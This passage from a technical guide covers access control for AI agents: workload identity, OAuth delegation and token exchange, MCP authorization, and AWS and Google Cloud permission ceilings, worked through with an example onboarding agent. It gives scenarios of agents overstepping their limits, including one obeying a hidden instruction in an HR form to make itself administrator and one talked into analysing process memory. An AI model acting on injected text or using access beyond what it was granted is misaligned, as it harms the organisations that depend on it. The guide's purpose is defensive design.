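The last two rows matter most in practice. Credentials often leak slowly, through a log that someone reads the next day or a laptop backup that turns up months later. A one-hour token will have expired by then. The 90-day figure is optimistic because it assumes that someone replaces the key on time and the old one stops working. A company can revoke a stolen key sooner only if it notices the theft.

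A token's shorter life hardly helps when the damage takes only seconds, as it did at PocketOS. An attacker who controls the agent's software can also keep requesting new tokens, because attestation requires no password and the software still has the properties being checked. SPIFFE relies on the company to isolate its programs well enough that one can't steal another's credentials, and doesn't specify how. The onboarding agent should therefore not share a process with tools that its builders don't trust.

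An attacker using prompt injection doesn't need to steal a credential, because the request comes from the real agent, on the right machine, with a valid token. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". It identifies the program but can't show whether the company wants the program's next action.

Temporary credentials can also make permanent changes. Malpedia's *UNC6426* describes attackers who used a compromised software package to steal a developer's GitHub token. They exploited the trust between GitHub and AWS, the same arrangement that the welcome-page job uses. The AWS role they reached had permissions broad enough to create a new administrator role, and they had full control in under 72 hours. They copied files from the victim's storage and destroyed data. The new administrator role would have remained even if the session had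 been shorter, but the attackers could not have created it from a role that lacked permission to create other roles.

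## Acting for a user without taking over the user's account

The workload identity that the onboarding agent gets from its platform is enough for runs that the HR system starts. When a person requests a change, the system that makes it also needs that person's identity. Suppose Marta's manager, Ines Duarte, asks the agent to give a contractor access to the payments team's shared folder, which Ines has permission to share herself.

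### Three ways to send the same request

| Design | What the collaboration suite checks | What its log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent logs in as Ines | Whether Ines may share the folder | Ines shared it |
| The agent acts only as itself | Whether the agent may share the folder | The agent shared it |
| The agent holds a delegated token that names both | Whether Ines may, whether the agent may, and whether the token covers sharing | The agent shared it for Ines |

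*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines impersonation as software acting as a user in such a way that the receiving system can't tell them apart. An impersonation token can be limited to a few actions or a short time, but the log still shows only Ines, just as it showed only Jonas when the agent used his account. AWS lists as a common mistake a form of impersonation in which an agent assumes a user's role and gets all the user's permissions for the whole session. Google Workspace's domain-wide delegation, despite its name, is also impersonation.

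An agent that acts only as itself leaves a clear record of its own actions, which suits the scheduled runs. South's 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, uses onboarding as an example of work that can last for weeks. A token tied to one user's session would expire midway, so the agent needs a lasting identity of its own. But if the agent sends Ines's request under that identity, the collaboration suite can't apply her limits because the request doesn't identify her.

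Delegation keeps both the agent's and the user's identities visible. AWS recommends sending the user's identity with the request as signed claims (statements inside a token) and never letting the agent use the user's credentials.

### How Ines gives consent

OAuth lets Ines authorize a program without giving it her password. An authorization server asks her for consent and issues the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence for MCP:

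1. The client around the model calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply shows where to find the authorization server and can list the scopes that the call needs.
2. The client opens Ines's browser at the authorization server. The request names the scopes and the MCP server that the token is for. It also includes a scrambled version of a secret that the client has just generated.
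3. Ines logs in on the authorization server's page and approves the scopes.
4. The browser carries a code back to the client. If the reply names the authorization server that sent it, the client checks that this is the one it expected.
5. The client sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server and receives an access token. Anyone who intercepted only the code could not do this.
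6. The client repeats its call with the token, and the MCP server checks that the token is meant for it.

If the agent later needs another permission, the MCP server refuses the call and lists the missing scope, and the client can ask Ines again. The client should request the scopes Ines already approved along with the new one to avoid losing them, so the token can gain permissions over time. Since people tend to approve frequent requests by reflex, South suggests that users or administrators set limits in advance.

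The resulting token often identifies both Ines and, through a client ID, the client. South warned that MCP's open registration let anyone get one of these IDs, with no link to an accountable person or company. The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecates that method in favor of a description that the client's owner publishes at a web address. Even a trustworthy client ID may identify only a chat application that thousands of companies use, rather than this company's onboarding agent.

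### Exchanging two tokens for one

Suppose Ines messages the agent from an internal chat page where she is already logged in. The page gives the agent a token that represents her, but the collaboration suite shouldn't accept that token, because it is meant for the agent. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) likewise prohibits MCP servers from passing a client's token to the service behind them. They need a separate token for that service.

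Token exchange, which Jones and colleagues define in the internet standard RFC 8693, is one way to get that token:

1. The agent gathers a subject token, which represents Ines, and an actor token, which represents the agent. It can obtain the actor token with its workload identity.
2. It sends both to the company's authorization server, with the name of the target service and the scope it wants.
3. The authorization server validates the tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ines. Her token can help by including a `may_act` claim that names the agent.
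4. If the company's policy allows the request, the authorization server issues a new token for the collaboration suite.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://files.company.example",
  "sub": "ines.duarte@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/hr/onboarding-agent" },
  "scope": "folder.invite",
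  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

The top-level `sub` (subject) claim identifies Ines, the user the agent is working for, and the `act` (actor) claim identifies the agent. The token comes from the issuer in `iss`, works only at the service in `aud`, and expires at the time in `exp`, given in seconds since the start of 1970.

The actor token is optional in the standard, but without it the exchange can produce only an impersonation token, with Ines as the subject and no actor. Even when the agent sends both tokens, the authorization server may leave out the `act` claim, so the company should inspect a real token before relying on its logs. Revoking Ines's original token doesn't automatically cancel the new one, which is a reason to keep the new one short-lived. One example token in the standard lasts 60 seconds.

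Okta, which sells identity software, describes a working demonstration in *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026). A security analyst asked an agent to investigate a server in Okta's lab. A token exchange produced a token naming both the analyst and the agent, and Okta's access product used it to issue a short-lived certificate for the server. The process took 37 seconds. The log contained seven linked events, all with the analyst's ID. Okta was demonstrating its own products, but the example shows that a log can record both identities all the way from login to the server. Microsoft Entra has login flows for the same purpose.

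### The overlap rule

An agent that acts for a user should be able to do only what the user may do, what the agent may do and what the user consented to. If *U*, *A* and *C* are those three sets of permissions, the effective permissions are their overlap:

*E = U ∩ A ∩ C*

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) similarly describes a grant as part of the user's authority, given under stated conditions and limited by the organisation's policy.

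The table applies the rule to Ines and to Jonas, the administrator. The possible actions are inviting someone to the payments folder, reading the folder, opening a sandbox, adding someone to a GitHub team and deleting a database.

| | Ines | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| The user may (*U*) | invite, read | invite, read, sandbox, team, delete |
| The agent may (*A*) | invite, sandbox, team | invite, sandbox, team |
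| The user consented to (*C*) | invite, read | invite, sandbox, delete |
| **Effective permissions (*E*)** | **invite** | **invite, sandbox** |

Ines consented to let the agent read the folder, but the agent has no permission to read it for anyone. Jonas may delete databases and consented to let the agent do so, but the agent still can't. If Jonas approved every action on the consent screen, the agent could also add people to the team, but it could never exceed its own three permissions. An administrator can therefore use the agent without giving it an administrator's power.

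RFC 8693 names the two parties but doesn't require any system to calculate the overlap. A service that reads the subject and scope but ignores the actor applies only *U* and *C*. In Jonas's case, the agent could then send invitations, open sandboxes and delete databases. To prevent the deletions, the company can configure the authorization server never to issue this agent a token with the deletion scope, whoever the user is.

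Scopes alone are also too coarse. `folder.invite` might cover every folder in the company, so the collaboration suite still has to check whether Ines may share a given folder. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds the context of the delegation, such as a particular project, to the access decision. Ines's grant could then apply to the payments project but not to another team she also manages.

The rule applies to each action separately. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a token that permits reading documents and sending email doesn't prohibit combining them to send a confidential document outside the company.

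### The confused deputy

If Ines, who isn't allowed to open a sandbox, asks the agent to open one for the contractor and the agent uses its own permission to do so, it becomes a confused deputy. Ines may mean no harm and may not know the rule exists.

With a delegated token, the cloud platform also checks Ines's permissions and refuses the request. This works only if the agent sends that token. The onboarding agent also has its own identity for scheduled runs, so the software around the model should choose which one to use based on how the run started. If the model could choose, a persuasive message from Ines might get it to use the agent's own permissions.

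The contractor may still need the sandbox. South describes Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard that lets an agent ask a person for approval on another device and continue with other work while it waits. The agent could send the request to Jonas's phone. If he approves, the agent can open the sandbox on his behalf, because he is allowed to open sandboxes, and the log will show his name. Otsuka and colleagues object that this kind of approval can't keep up with the number of actions agents take. This is a serious problem for an agent that makes hundreds of changes a minute, but the onboarding agent would send Jonas perhaps a few requests a month.

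MCP servers can also become confused deputies. A server that connects many clients to one outside service may use a single client ID there, so the service can't tell the clients apart. An attacker could register a malicious client with the server and exploit consent that a user gave for a different client. The protocol therefore requires such a server to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before forwarding a request.

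### An agent that a whole team shares

The overlap rule assumes one user. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer is allowed to see salaries, but most people in the channel are not. If the agent looks up an answer with the officer's permissions and posts it, everyone in the channel can read it.

Checking the permissions of whoever asked doesn't solve this. If the officer asks the question, the lookup is legitimate, and the leak happens when the agent posts the answer. The agent would have to use only information that every reader may see:

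| Member of the channel | May read |
|---|---|
| Chief financial officer | salaries, budget, project plan |
| Ines | budget, project plan |
| Marta | project plan |
| **Everyone** | **project plan** |

Each new member can further shrink the overlap in members' permissions, and someone who joins next month may be able to read answers that the agent posted today. South found no standard method for calculating this overlap and no popular protocol for shared agents. Systems that decide access from the attributes of each user and document can help, but they are complicated to set up.

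A simpler solution is to give the shared agent its own identity, with access only to what the whole channel may read, and have it send anything more sensitive in a private message under the asker's delegated token. The agent will be less useful in the channel, but it can't reveal salaries there if its own identity has no access to them.

### Narrowing permissions at each handoff

An agent may pass part of a task to another agent. Suppose the onboarding agent asks a file agent to share the folder. The file agent needs only the permission to invite people. No step should have a permission that the previous step lacked, so if *Kᵢ* is the set of permissions at step *i*, then *Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ* should hold. Specialists call this scope attenuation.

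Under RFC 8693, a token can record the handoff by placing one `act` claim inside another, with the file agent as the outer actor and the onboarding agent as the inner one. RFC 8693 specifies that earlier actors are for information only, and a service must not consider them when it decides whether to allow a request. The record therefore helps an investigator afterwards but does not limit what the file agent can do.

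*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that, as a result, an agent can request and receive scopes that an earlier agent in the chain never had. If Ines may delete the folder, the file agent could request the deletion scope too. The authorization server's policy determines whether it gets that scope. A company can write a policy that prevents any exchange from adding a scope missing from the token presented, but it shouldn't assume that its authorization server came with one.

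Some newer token formats enforce the narrowing themselves. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, notes that in OAuth only the authorization server can narrow a token's scopes. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder add restrictions. With a macaroon, the onboarding agent could restrict its own token to one folder and pass it on without contacting a server. Nested `act` claims can record the delegation chain in OAuth's token exchange, contrary to *AIP*'s claim that the exchange leaves no such record.

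Macaroons are hard to revoke. If Ines withdraws her consent, South sees no clear way to cancel restricted copies that agents have already passed on. A central authorization server slows each handoff but can refuse the next exchange. South suggests limiting how many times a credential can be used, so that a late revocation does less harm. Inside one company, where all agents can reach the same authorization server, token exchange with a strict policy is the easier choice.

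### What the standards cover so far

RFC 8693 is a finished standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Much of what agents need beyond it is still in drafts, which can change or expire.

Work on passing a user's identity between organisations is the closest to completion. In May, the IETF (2026) asked for final comments on a mechanism that preserves identity and authorization information between organisations. Its *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page lists the June version as approved but not yet announced.

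Another draft, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), lets a company's identity provider, the service where employees sign in, arrange access between applications. The method is based on token exchange, and an optional Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension already uses it. Administrators decide centrally which MCP servers employees' clients may reach, and employees no longer see a consent screen for each one. In the overlap rule, *C* then comes from the company's policy instead of from Ines. WorkOS, a vendor of login software, notes that the extension is marked stable although the draft it builds on is not yet a standard.

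There is less agreement on how a token should describe the agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds no consistent way to represent a user and an actor across different kinds of token. Okta's demonstration, for example, identified the agent in a claim called `cid`, so a service that checked only the `act` claim would not have found it. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that `act` records only the identity of each actor in a chain.

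MCP's authorization rules became stricter in July. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, explains that the changes respond to confused-deputy failures and to servers accepting tokens meant for other servers. Clients must now name the server that a token is for, and servers must reject any other token. In *MCP's Auth Hardening*, Tigera, a security vendor, objects that the specification still doesn't cover delegation, audit or the agent's identity. A server could follow all the token rules and still record an agent's action under Ines's name alone.

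### Is an agent a kind of service account?

Specialists disagree about whether agents need a new kind of identity. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue in their draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that they don't. They describe an agent as a workload, a running program that calls other services. It therefore needs an identifier, a credential and permissions, as other programs do, and SPIFFE and OAuth already provide these. If each vendor invents its own system, the systems may not work together, and engineers will repeat decades of work.

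This argument is strong because GitHub can check a request to add someone to a team without knowing whether a language model or a fixed script chose it. But the draft calls static API keys, like those stored for old service accounts, an antipattern (a common but bad solution). When an agent acts for a user, the draft requires systems to use that user's identity in their decisions and logs. Employees of companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta wrote the draft. An IETF working group adopted it, and a new version replaced it in September.

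Okta disagrees with the draft in its post, although one of its employees helped write the draft. It argues that the principal is now a human and an agent together, and that a service account leaves out the human. It adds that a service account follows its code, whereas an agent can be manipulated by text. In Okta's demonstration, the model eventually agreed to analyse a process's memory, which the agent wasn't supposed to do, and a rule on the server blocked it. Okta sells products for managing agents' identities, so it benefits if customers find service accounts inadequate. Yet its demonstration used token exchange and a short-lived certificate, and Okta says in the post that companies don't need new tools.

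Otsuka and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that an agent's behaviour can change when someone edits its instructions or replaces its model, even if its credential stays the same. They conclude that identity for AI has to be designed from first principles. South expects a more modest change in the near term, an "enhanced service account" whose token also lists the agent's model, provider and version. A service could then refuse a version that the company hasn't tested, but it still couldn't predict what an approved version would do.

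*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) notes that a service account alone doesn't record who is responsible for the agent, what its task is or how independently it may act. But Bradshaw also writes that the label matters less than the controls attached to it. That seems right within one company, where the onboarding agent can use a workload identity for its scheduled runs and delegated tokens for Ines's requests, and the company can keep those three facts about the agent in its directory.

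The case for a new approach is stronger when agents work across companies. SPIFFE relies on a platform that can inspect the environment where the agent runs, and South points out that an outside company cannot do this. That company needs proof of who runs the agent and whom the agent represents, and it must be able to check that proof itself.

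## AWS and Google Cloud: roles and permission ceilings

When the HR system records Marta as a new hire, the onboarding agent authenticates to the company's cloud platform with a certificate or signed token and requests a sandbox. The platform then checks what the agent is allowed to do. AWS and Google Cloud both let a company grant permissions in one policy and cap them in another, so a mistake in the grant doesn't necessarily give the agent access to the whole environment.

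### Taking on an AWS role

If the company uses AWS, the onboarding agent takes on a role much as the welcome-page job did. AWS checks the role's trust policy, then returns temporary credentials. A separate permissions policy specifies what the role's holder may do. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, the credentials consist of an access key ID, a secret key and a session token, and the software that requests them must name the session, for example `run-2041`. AWS then treats each request made with these credentials as coming from that session of the role.

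An agent can also use one role to take on another, and AWS then limits the second session to an hour. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents, an agent runs under an execution role whose permissions apply to everything it does. AWS recommends keeping that role for basics, such as writing logs, and taking on a further role for each tool. For example, a tool that reads a template then never has credentials that can open a sandbox.

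### Four kinds of policy

In the table below, an AWS account is a container for cloud resources, with its own users and roles. A company can have many accounts, grouped into an organisation.

| Policy | Where it applies | Who usually writes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | One role or user | The team that runs the agent | Grants permissions |
| Session policy | One session of a role | The developers of the agent's software | Narrows the role for that session |
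| Permission boundary | One role or user | The security team | Caps what the identity policy can grant |
| Service control policy (SCP) | One AWS account, a group of accounts or the organisation | The central cloud team | Caps every user and role in those accounts |

Only the identity policy grants anything. An action needs permission from every policy in the table that the company has set, and an explicit denial in any of them blocks it. Let *I*, *S*, *B* and *O* be the actions that the identity policy, session policy, boundary and SCPs allow, and *D* the actions that any policy explicitly denies. The agent's effective permissions are:

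*E = (I ∩ S ∩ B ∩ O) ∖ D*

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user named Shirley. Her boundary allows storage, monitoring and virtual machines, while her only identity policy allows creating users. No action is allowed by both, so Shirley can't do anything in AWS.

The policies also differ in who can loosen them. The software that takes on a role chooses the session policy and can leave it out. A session policy therefore helps when the model picks a bad action, but an attacker who controls the software could request a new session without one and get all of the role's permissions.

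A permissions boundary still limits the onboarding agent if its team adds too many permissions to the agent's identity policy, provided the team can't also edit the boundary. AWS recommends boundaries on all agent roles for this reason. But when a developer lets a coding assistant use their own role, a boundary on that role also restricts the developer.

SCPs restrict even an account's administrators. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, a user can't do what an SCP blocks, even if an administrator attaches a policy that allows the user every action. SCPs don't affect service-linked roles, which AWS services use for their own work. They also have no effect in the organisation's management account, so the company should run the onboarding agent in a member account.

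### When a resource has its own policy

The formula leaves out resource policies, which are attached to the resource instead of the role. A storage bucket (AWS's term for a container of files) can have a policy that lets the onboarding agent read it. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that permissions from identity policies and resource policies add up within an account, so either can be enough to grant access. The owner of a bucket could give the agent access that the agent's team never requested.

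Whether the ceilings still hold depends on how the resource policy refers to the agent. AWS (2025) distinguishes several cases for resources in the same account:

| The resource policy grants access to | Must the boundary and session policy also allow it? |
|---|---|
| The role, `role/onboarding-agent` | Yes |
| One session, `assumed-role/onboarding-agent/run-2041` | No |
| Everyone (`*`), with an `aws:PrincipalArn` condition that names the role | No |

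If *R* is what resource policies grant to the role, and *R′* is what they grant in either of the other two ways, the full rule for the agent's role is:

*E = ((((I ∪ R) ∩ S ∩ B) ∪ R′) ∩ O) ∖ D*

The SCPs and explicit denials still apply to everything, but the boundary and the session policy don't limit *R′*. AWS illustrates the danger with a user named Nikhil, whose boundary doesn't mention Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and keys. He can still read a secret if its own policy lets him. The boundary explicitly denies him access to the company's log bucket, so no policy on that bucket can grant it.

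A boundary that only omits customer databases is weaker than one that denies access to them. The company should therefore explicitly deny access to the few things the onboarding agent must never reach, such as payroll files and stored secrets.

An identity policy alone isn't enough to take on a role or use an encryption key, because the role's trust policy or the key's own policy must also allow it. An SCP doesn't restrict users from outside the organisation, so if a bucket's policy lets in a user from another company, only that user's own organisation can cap their access with an SCP. To limit outsiders, a company can use AWS resource control policies, which cap access to its resources whoever makes the request.

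### The onboarding agent's policy

CloudFormation is an AWS service that builds a group of resources, called a stack, from a template. If Marta's sandbox is a stack, the company can approve one template and let the agent use nothing else. AWS's *Sample identity-based policies for CloudFormation* has a policy that works this way. Adapted for the onboarding agent, it might look like this:

```json
{
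  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "CreateSandbox",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "cloudformation:CreateStack",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:cloudformation:eu-west-1:111122223333:stack/sandbox-*/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "cloudformation:TemplateUrl": "https://example-templates.s3.amazonaws.com/sandbox.yaml",
          "cloudformation:RoleArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/sandbox-builder"
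        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ReadTemplate",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-templates/sandbox.yaml"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "UseBuilderRole",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "iam:PassRole",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/sandbox-builder"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NeverChangePermissions",
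      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "iam:Add*", "iam:Attach*", "iam:Create*", "iam:Delete*",
        "iam:Detach*", "iam:Put*", "iam:Remove*", "iam:Set*",
        "iam:Tag*", "iam:Untag*", "iam:Update*"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The long names that begin with `arn` identify resources, and `111122223333` is the account number.

`CreateSandbox` lets the agent create stacks whose names begin with `sandbox-`, but only from the approved template. If the agent sends its own template instead of the approved template's URL, the request has no matching `TemplateUrl`, so the statement doesn't apply and AWS denies the request. The request must also name `sandbox-builder`, the role CloudFormation uses to build the sandbox.

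`ReadTemplate` gives the agent read access to the template. The agent must not have write access, or it could put anything into the approved file.

`NeverChangePermissions` blocks the agent from editing users, roles and their policies. It doesn't simply deny `iam:*`, meaning every action in AWS's permission system, because the agent needs one of those actions, `iam:PassRole`, to name the builder role. The agent can't edit a bucket's policy either, because no statement allows it.

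A working version would also let the agent check whether a stack is finished. The agent doesn't need to update or delete stacks, so the policy doesn't include those actions. The policy doesn't limit how many sandboxes the agent opens, so if a faulty import marked 400 employees as new hires, the agent could open 400 sandboxes.

Companies that copy such policies should test them first. One sample in AWS's *Service roles for CloudFormation* has a role in the `Resource` line of its statement about creating stacks. AWS's CloudFormation reference lists a stack as the required resource for that action, so the sample as printed wouldn't allow anyone to create a stack.

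### One allowed request and one refused

Suppose the agent asks for Marta's sandbox. Later, it reads an HR form in which someone has hidden an instruction to make itself an administrator, and it obeys. The company has a boundary that allows only the actions in the agent's policy, SCPs that allow CloudFormation, and a session policy that limits this run to Marta's stack. AWS goes through its checks in this order:

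| Check | Create `sandbox-marta-lopes` | Attach `AdministratorAccess` to `onboarding-agent` |
|---|---|---|
| Action | `cloudformation:CreateStack` | `iam:AttachRolePolicy` |
| Does any policy explicitly deny it? | No | Yes, `NeverChangePermissions` covers `iam:Attach*` |
| Do the SCPs allow it? | Yes | AWS has already refused |
| Does a resource policy grant it? | No, so the identity policy must | |
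| Does the identity policy allow it? | Yes, the stack name, template and builder role all match | |
| Does the boundary allow it? | Yes | |
| Does the session policy allow it? | Yes, for this stack | |
| **Result** | **Allowed** | **Refused** |

AWS separately checks whether the agent may pass the builder role to CloudFormation. The boundary and session policy must both allow this and allow the agent to read the template. If either does not allow one of these actions, the agent can't perform it, even if the identity policy permits it.

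AWS would have refused the second request even without `NeverChangePermissions`, since nothing in the policy allows it. But if someone mistakenly attached a broader policy to the role, the explicit denial would still block the request. The denial is safer still in the boundary or an SCP, where the agent's own team can't remove it. In the UNC6426 attack, intruders used a role that could create an administrator role, and a denial like this one would have stopped that step.

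### Starting a workload means using its role

The agent's policy does not allow it to create virtual machines, networks or storage, but Marta's sandbox may include all of them because CloudFormation builds them with the permissions of the `sandbox-builder` role. Without such a role, CloudFormation would use the agent's own permissions, and the agent would need permission to create every resource in the template. It could then also create those resources outside the template.

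This arrangement moves power from the agent to the builder role, and the agent's boundary and denials don't limit what that role does. CloudFormation can create roles and policies as well as machines. AWS's *Best practices for configuring identity-based policies for least-privilege CloudFormation access* warns that someone could use a stack to create a highly privileged identity for themselves. The company should therefore give the builder role only the permissions that the sandbox template requires, which normally don't include permission to change anyone's access.

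If Marta's sandbox needs its own role, the company can require the builder to attach a boundary to any role it creates. In an AWS example, María lets her colleague Zhang create users only if he attaches a boundary she has written. When he forgets, the request fails. María also denies him permission to edit or remove the boundary, so he can't create an unrestricted user and log in as that user.

The same risk arises with any service that runs programs. Suppose the onboarding agent can't read payroll files but can start a program on AWS and choose the program's role. It can start one with the role `payroll-export` and have it read and return the files, without holding that role's credentials.

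AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* explains that `iam:PassRole` controls this choice. For a service to use the role:

- the caller must have permission to pass that particular role;
- the role's trust policy must let the service take it on;
- the caller and the role must be in the same AWS account.

AWS warns against granting `iam:PassRole` on all roles, because the caller might then pass a role far more powerful than their own. For the onboarding agent, the company can limit `iam:PassRole` to `sandbox-builder` and set that role's trust policy so that only CloudFormation can assume it. The agent then can't use the role directly or pass it to another service.

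Limiting `iam:PassRole` doesn't stop an agent from using a role that a workload already has. Once a stack has a service role, CloudFormation uses it for every operation on that stack, and nobody can remove it. AWS's *CloudFormation service role* warns that anyone allowed to operate on the stack can use that role, even without permission to pass it. If the agent could update the stack that runs the company's shop, it could change that stack using the service role's permissions.

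A company reviewing an agent's permissions should therefore check the role behind every workload the agent can start, update or call. A harmless-sounding permission, such as "invoke function", may give the agent access to everything the function's role allows.

### AWS's markers for agent requests

The onboarding agent has its own role, so its limits don't affect anyone else. A coding assistant often works under the role of the developer using it, so a rule that stops the assistant from deleting files would normally stop the developer too.

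In 2026, AWS offered a way to separate the two. It runs several MCP servers for its customers, and one of them, the AWS MCP Server, can call over 15,000 AWS APIs. Connecting an agent to it adds no AWS permissions, but the agent can use those that the developer already has. AWS now adds two markers to each request that its managed servers pass on:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any managed MCP server.
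- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` names the server, such as `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

A policy can then deny an action only when the marker is present. This statement prevents deletion through the managed servers:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteBucket"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  }
}
```

If the developer tries to delete a file from the AWS console, the request has no marker, so the denial doesn't apply and AWS allows the deletion. If the assistant tries to delete the same file through the managed server, AWS refuses. An organisation can put a similar statement in an SCP to block all agent traffic through these servers.

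These conditions are easy to get wrong. AWS published two sample policies meant to allow work on EKS, its service for running containerized applications, through the EKS server but not through other managed servers. One denies the work whenever the server's name is not `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`. A "not equals" test in an AWS policy also matches when the name is missing, so this sample locks out developers who work on EKS directly. The other sample avoids this by denying the work only if `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is also true.

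AWS adds the markers itself, and callers can't forge them. A company that runs its own MCP server has to add its own markers. When the server assumes a role, it can attach session tags, which are labels such as `AccessType: AI` that a policy can check. This protection is weaker because it depends on nobody having altered the server's code.

Requests that bypass the MCP server do not carry the markers, so the statement above does not block a deletion command that an assistant runs from the shell. For these requests, AWS relies on limits on the role itself, which apply however the assistant reaches AWS.

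A company can close the gap by removing shell access, which the onboarding agent doesn't need. A coding assistant needs a shell to run tests, so the markers may catch some of its mistakes but can't replace a narrower role.

### Allow, deny and boundary policies in Google Cloud

Google Cloud arranges resources in a tree. An organisation contains folders, folders contain projects, and projects contain databases, machines and files. Three kinds of policy decide who can use them:

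- An allow policy sits on a resource and grants principals roles there.
- A deny policy sits on a project, folder or organisation and stops the principals it lists from using certain permissions. Google Cloud's *IAM policy types* explains that everything below that point in the tree inherits the denial.
- A principal access boundary sits on a set of principals and defines which resources they are eligible to access. Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies* notes that without one, a principal is eligible to access any Google Cloud resource, in any organisation, if an allow policy there lets it in.

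In Google Cloud, a principal can use a permission on a resource only if an allow policy grants it, no deny policy blocks it and no boundary policy excludes the resource.

Suppose the company moves its sandboxes to a Google Cloud folder called `sandboxes`. An allow policy on that folder lets the onboarding agent create sandboxes there. A deny policy on the organisation stops the agent from changing anyone's permissions, and a boundary makes it eligible to access only that folder. If an engineer then mistakenly grants every agent read access to the project with the customer database, the onboarding agent still can't read the database, because the project is outside its boundary.

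An AWS permission boundary lists actions and can restrict them to certain resources. Google's boundary limits where a principal can act, so the company needs a deny policy or a narrower role to let the agent create sandboxes but not delete them. AWS lets a resource policy bypass a boundary by naming a session, but Google describes no such exception.

According to Google Cloud's *Permissions that principal access boundary policies block*, a boundary policy can block only the permissions on a fixed list set by its enforcement version. Google adds permissions in newer versions, so the company should check that its version covers the services it wants to protect.

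The company can apply all three kinds of policy directly to an agent's identity if it uses Agent Identity, the Google feature that gives each deployed agent a certificate. Google Cloud can also do part of what AWS does with its markers. SecurityBrief reports that administrators can write conditions that restrict access to particular MCP servers and tools.

### Default roles that were too broad

A developer who follows a quick-start guide may never use these controls or write a policy, because the deployment tool supplies a default role. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined such defaults on AWS and Google Cloud.

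Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) concerns Vertex AI Agent Engine, a Google Cloud service that hosts AI agents. By default, agents on it acted through a "service agent", Google's term for an account that it manages. That account could list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. An agent built to answer questions about holiday rules could therefore have read payroll exports if the company stored them in a bucket in the same project.

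The account could also download restricted software images that belonged to Google. Google told the researchers that other controls prevented the account from altering the images used in production.

Unit 42 also objected to the default scopes, which covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive and could not be edited by customers. The agent also needed Google Workspace permissions, which it lacked by default, so the scopes alone did not give it access to anyone's mailbox. The concern was that a later grant might give the agent more access than the administrator expected.

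Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they can access. It also recommended that customers replace the default service account with their own and give it only the permissions the agent needs. Google has since changed the deployment process, but Unit 42 does not report that Google narrowed the default account's permissions. A company with an older deployment should check which account its agents use.

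Amazon Bedrock AgentCore had a similar problem in its starter toolkit, a command-line tool for deploying agents. AWS advertises the toolkit's automatic role creation as "Instant Setup". Unit 42 found that the resulting role covered the whole AWS account instead of the one agent, which could:

- read and alter the stored conversations of every other agent, if it knew the identifier of their memory store;
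- run code in any of the account's code interpreters, which have roles of their own;
- download any software image in the account's registry, including images of unrelated programs;
- start any other agent.

Permission to start a workload, such as a code interpreter or another agent, can let an agent use that workload's role. An agent with a modest job could therefore call one with much broader permissions. Unit 42 also found a memory identifier inside a downloaded image, so requiring the identifier offered little protection.

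Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. AWS told the researchers that the generated roles don't follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing.

A warning may not be enough, because a generated role can outlast the trial just as a borrowed login can. The role also determines how much harm a later flaw can do. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes two flaws in AgentCore's software, now fixed, that could expose a code interpreter's credentials. The role the customer had attached determined what an attacker could do with those credentials.

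For agents that already run under a broad role, AWS recommends a tool that compares the role's permissions with the actions in its logs and proposes a narrower policy. A person needs to review the proposed policy, because the logs may include actions that the agent should never have taken and may lack rare ones that it needs. The onboarding agent's team can instead start from the list of steps in the agent's task.

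A company can also stop the toolkit from creating such roles. The toolkit uses the developer's permissions to create its role. If developers may create roles only with the company's boundary attached, as María required of Zhang, AWS will refuse to create a role that lacks it. The developer will then have to create a suitable role before the agent can run.

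## Microsoft Entra: agent identities in Azure and Microsoft 365

Microsoft Entra ID is the directory service that controls which people and software can access Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook, Teams and SharePoint. Each organisation has its own directory, called a tenant. If the onboarding agent's company kept its sandboxes in Azure and its channels and folders in Microsoft 365, the agent would get its tokens for both from Entra.

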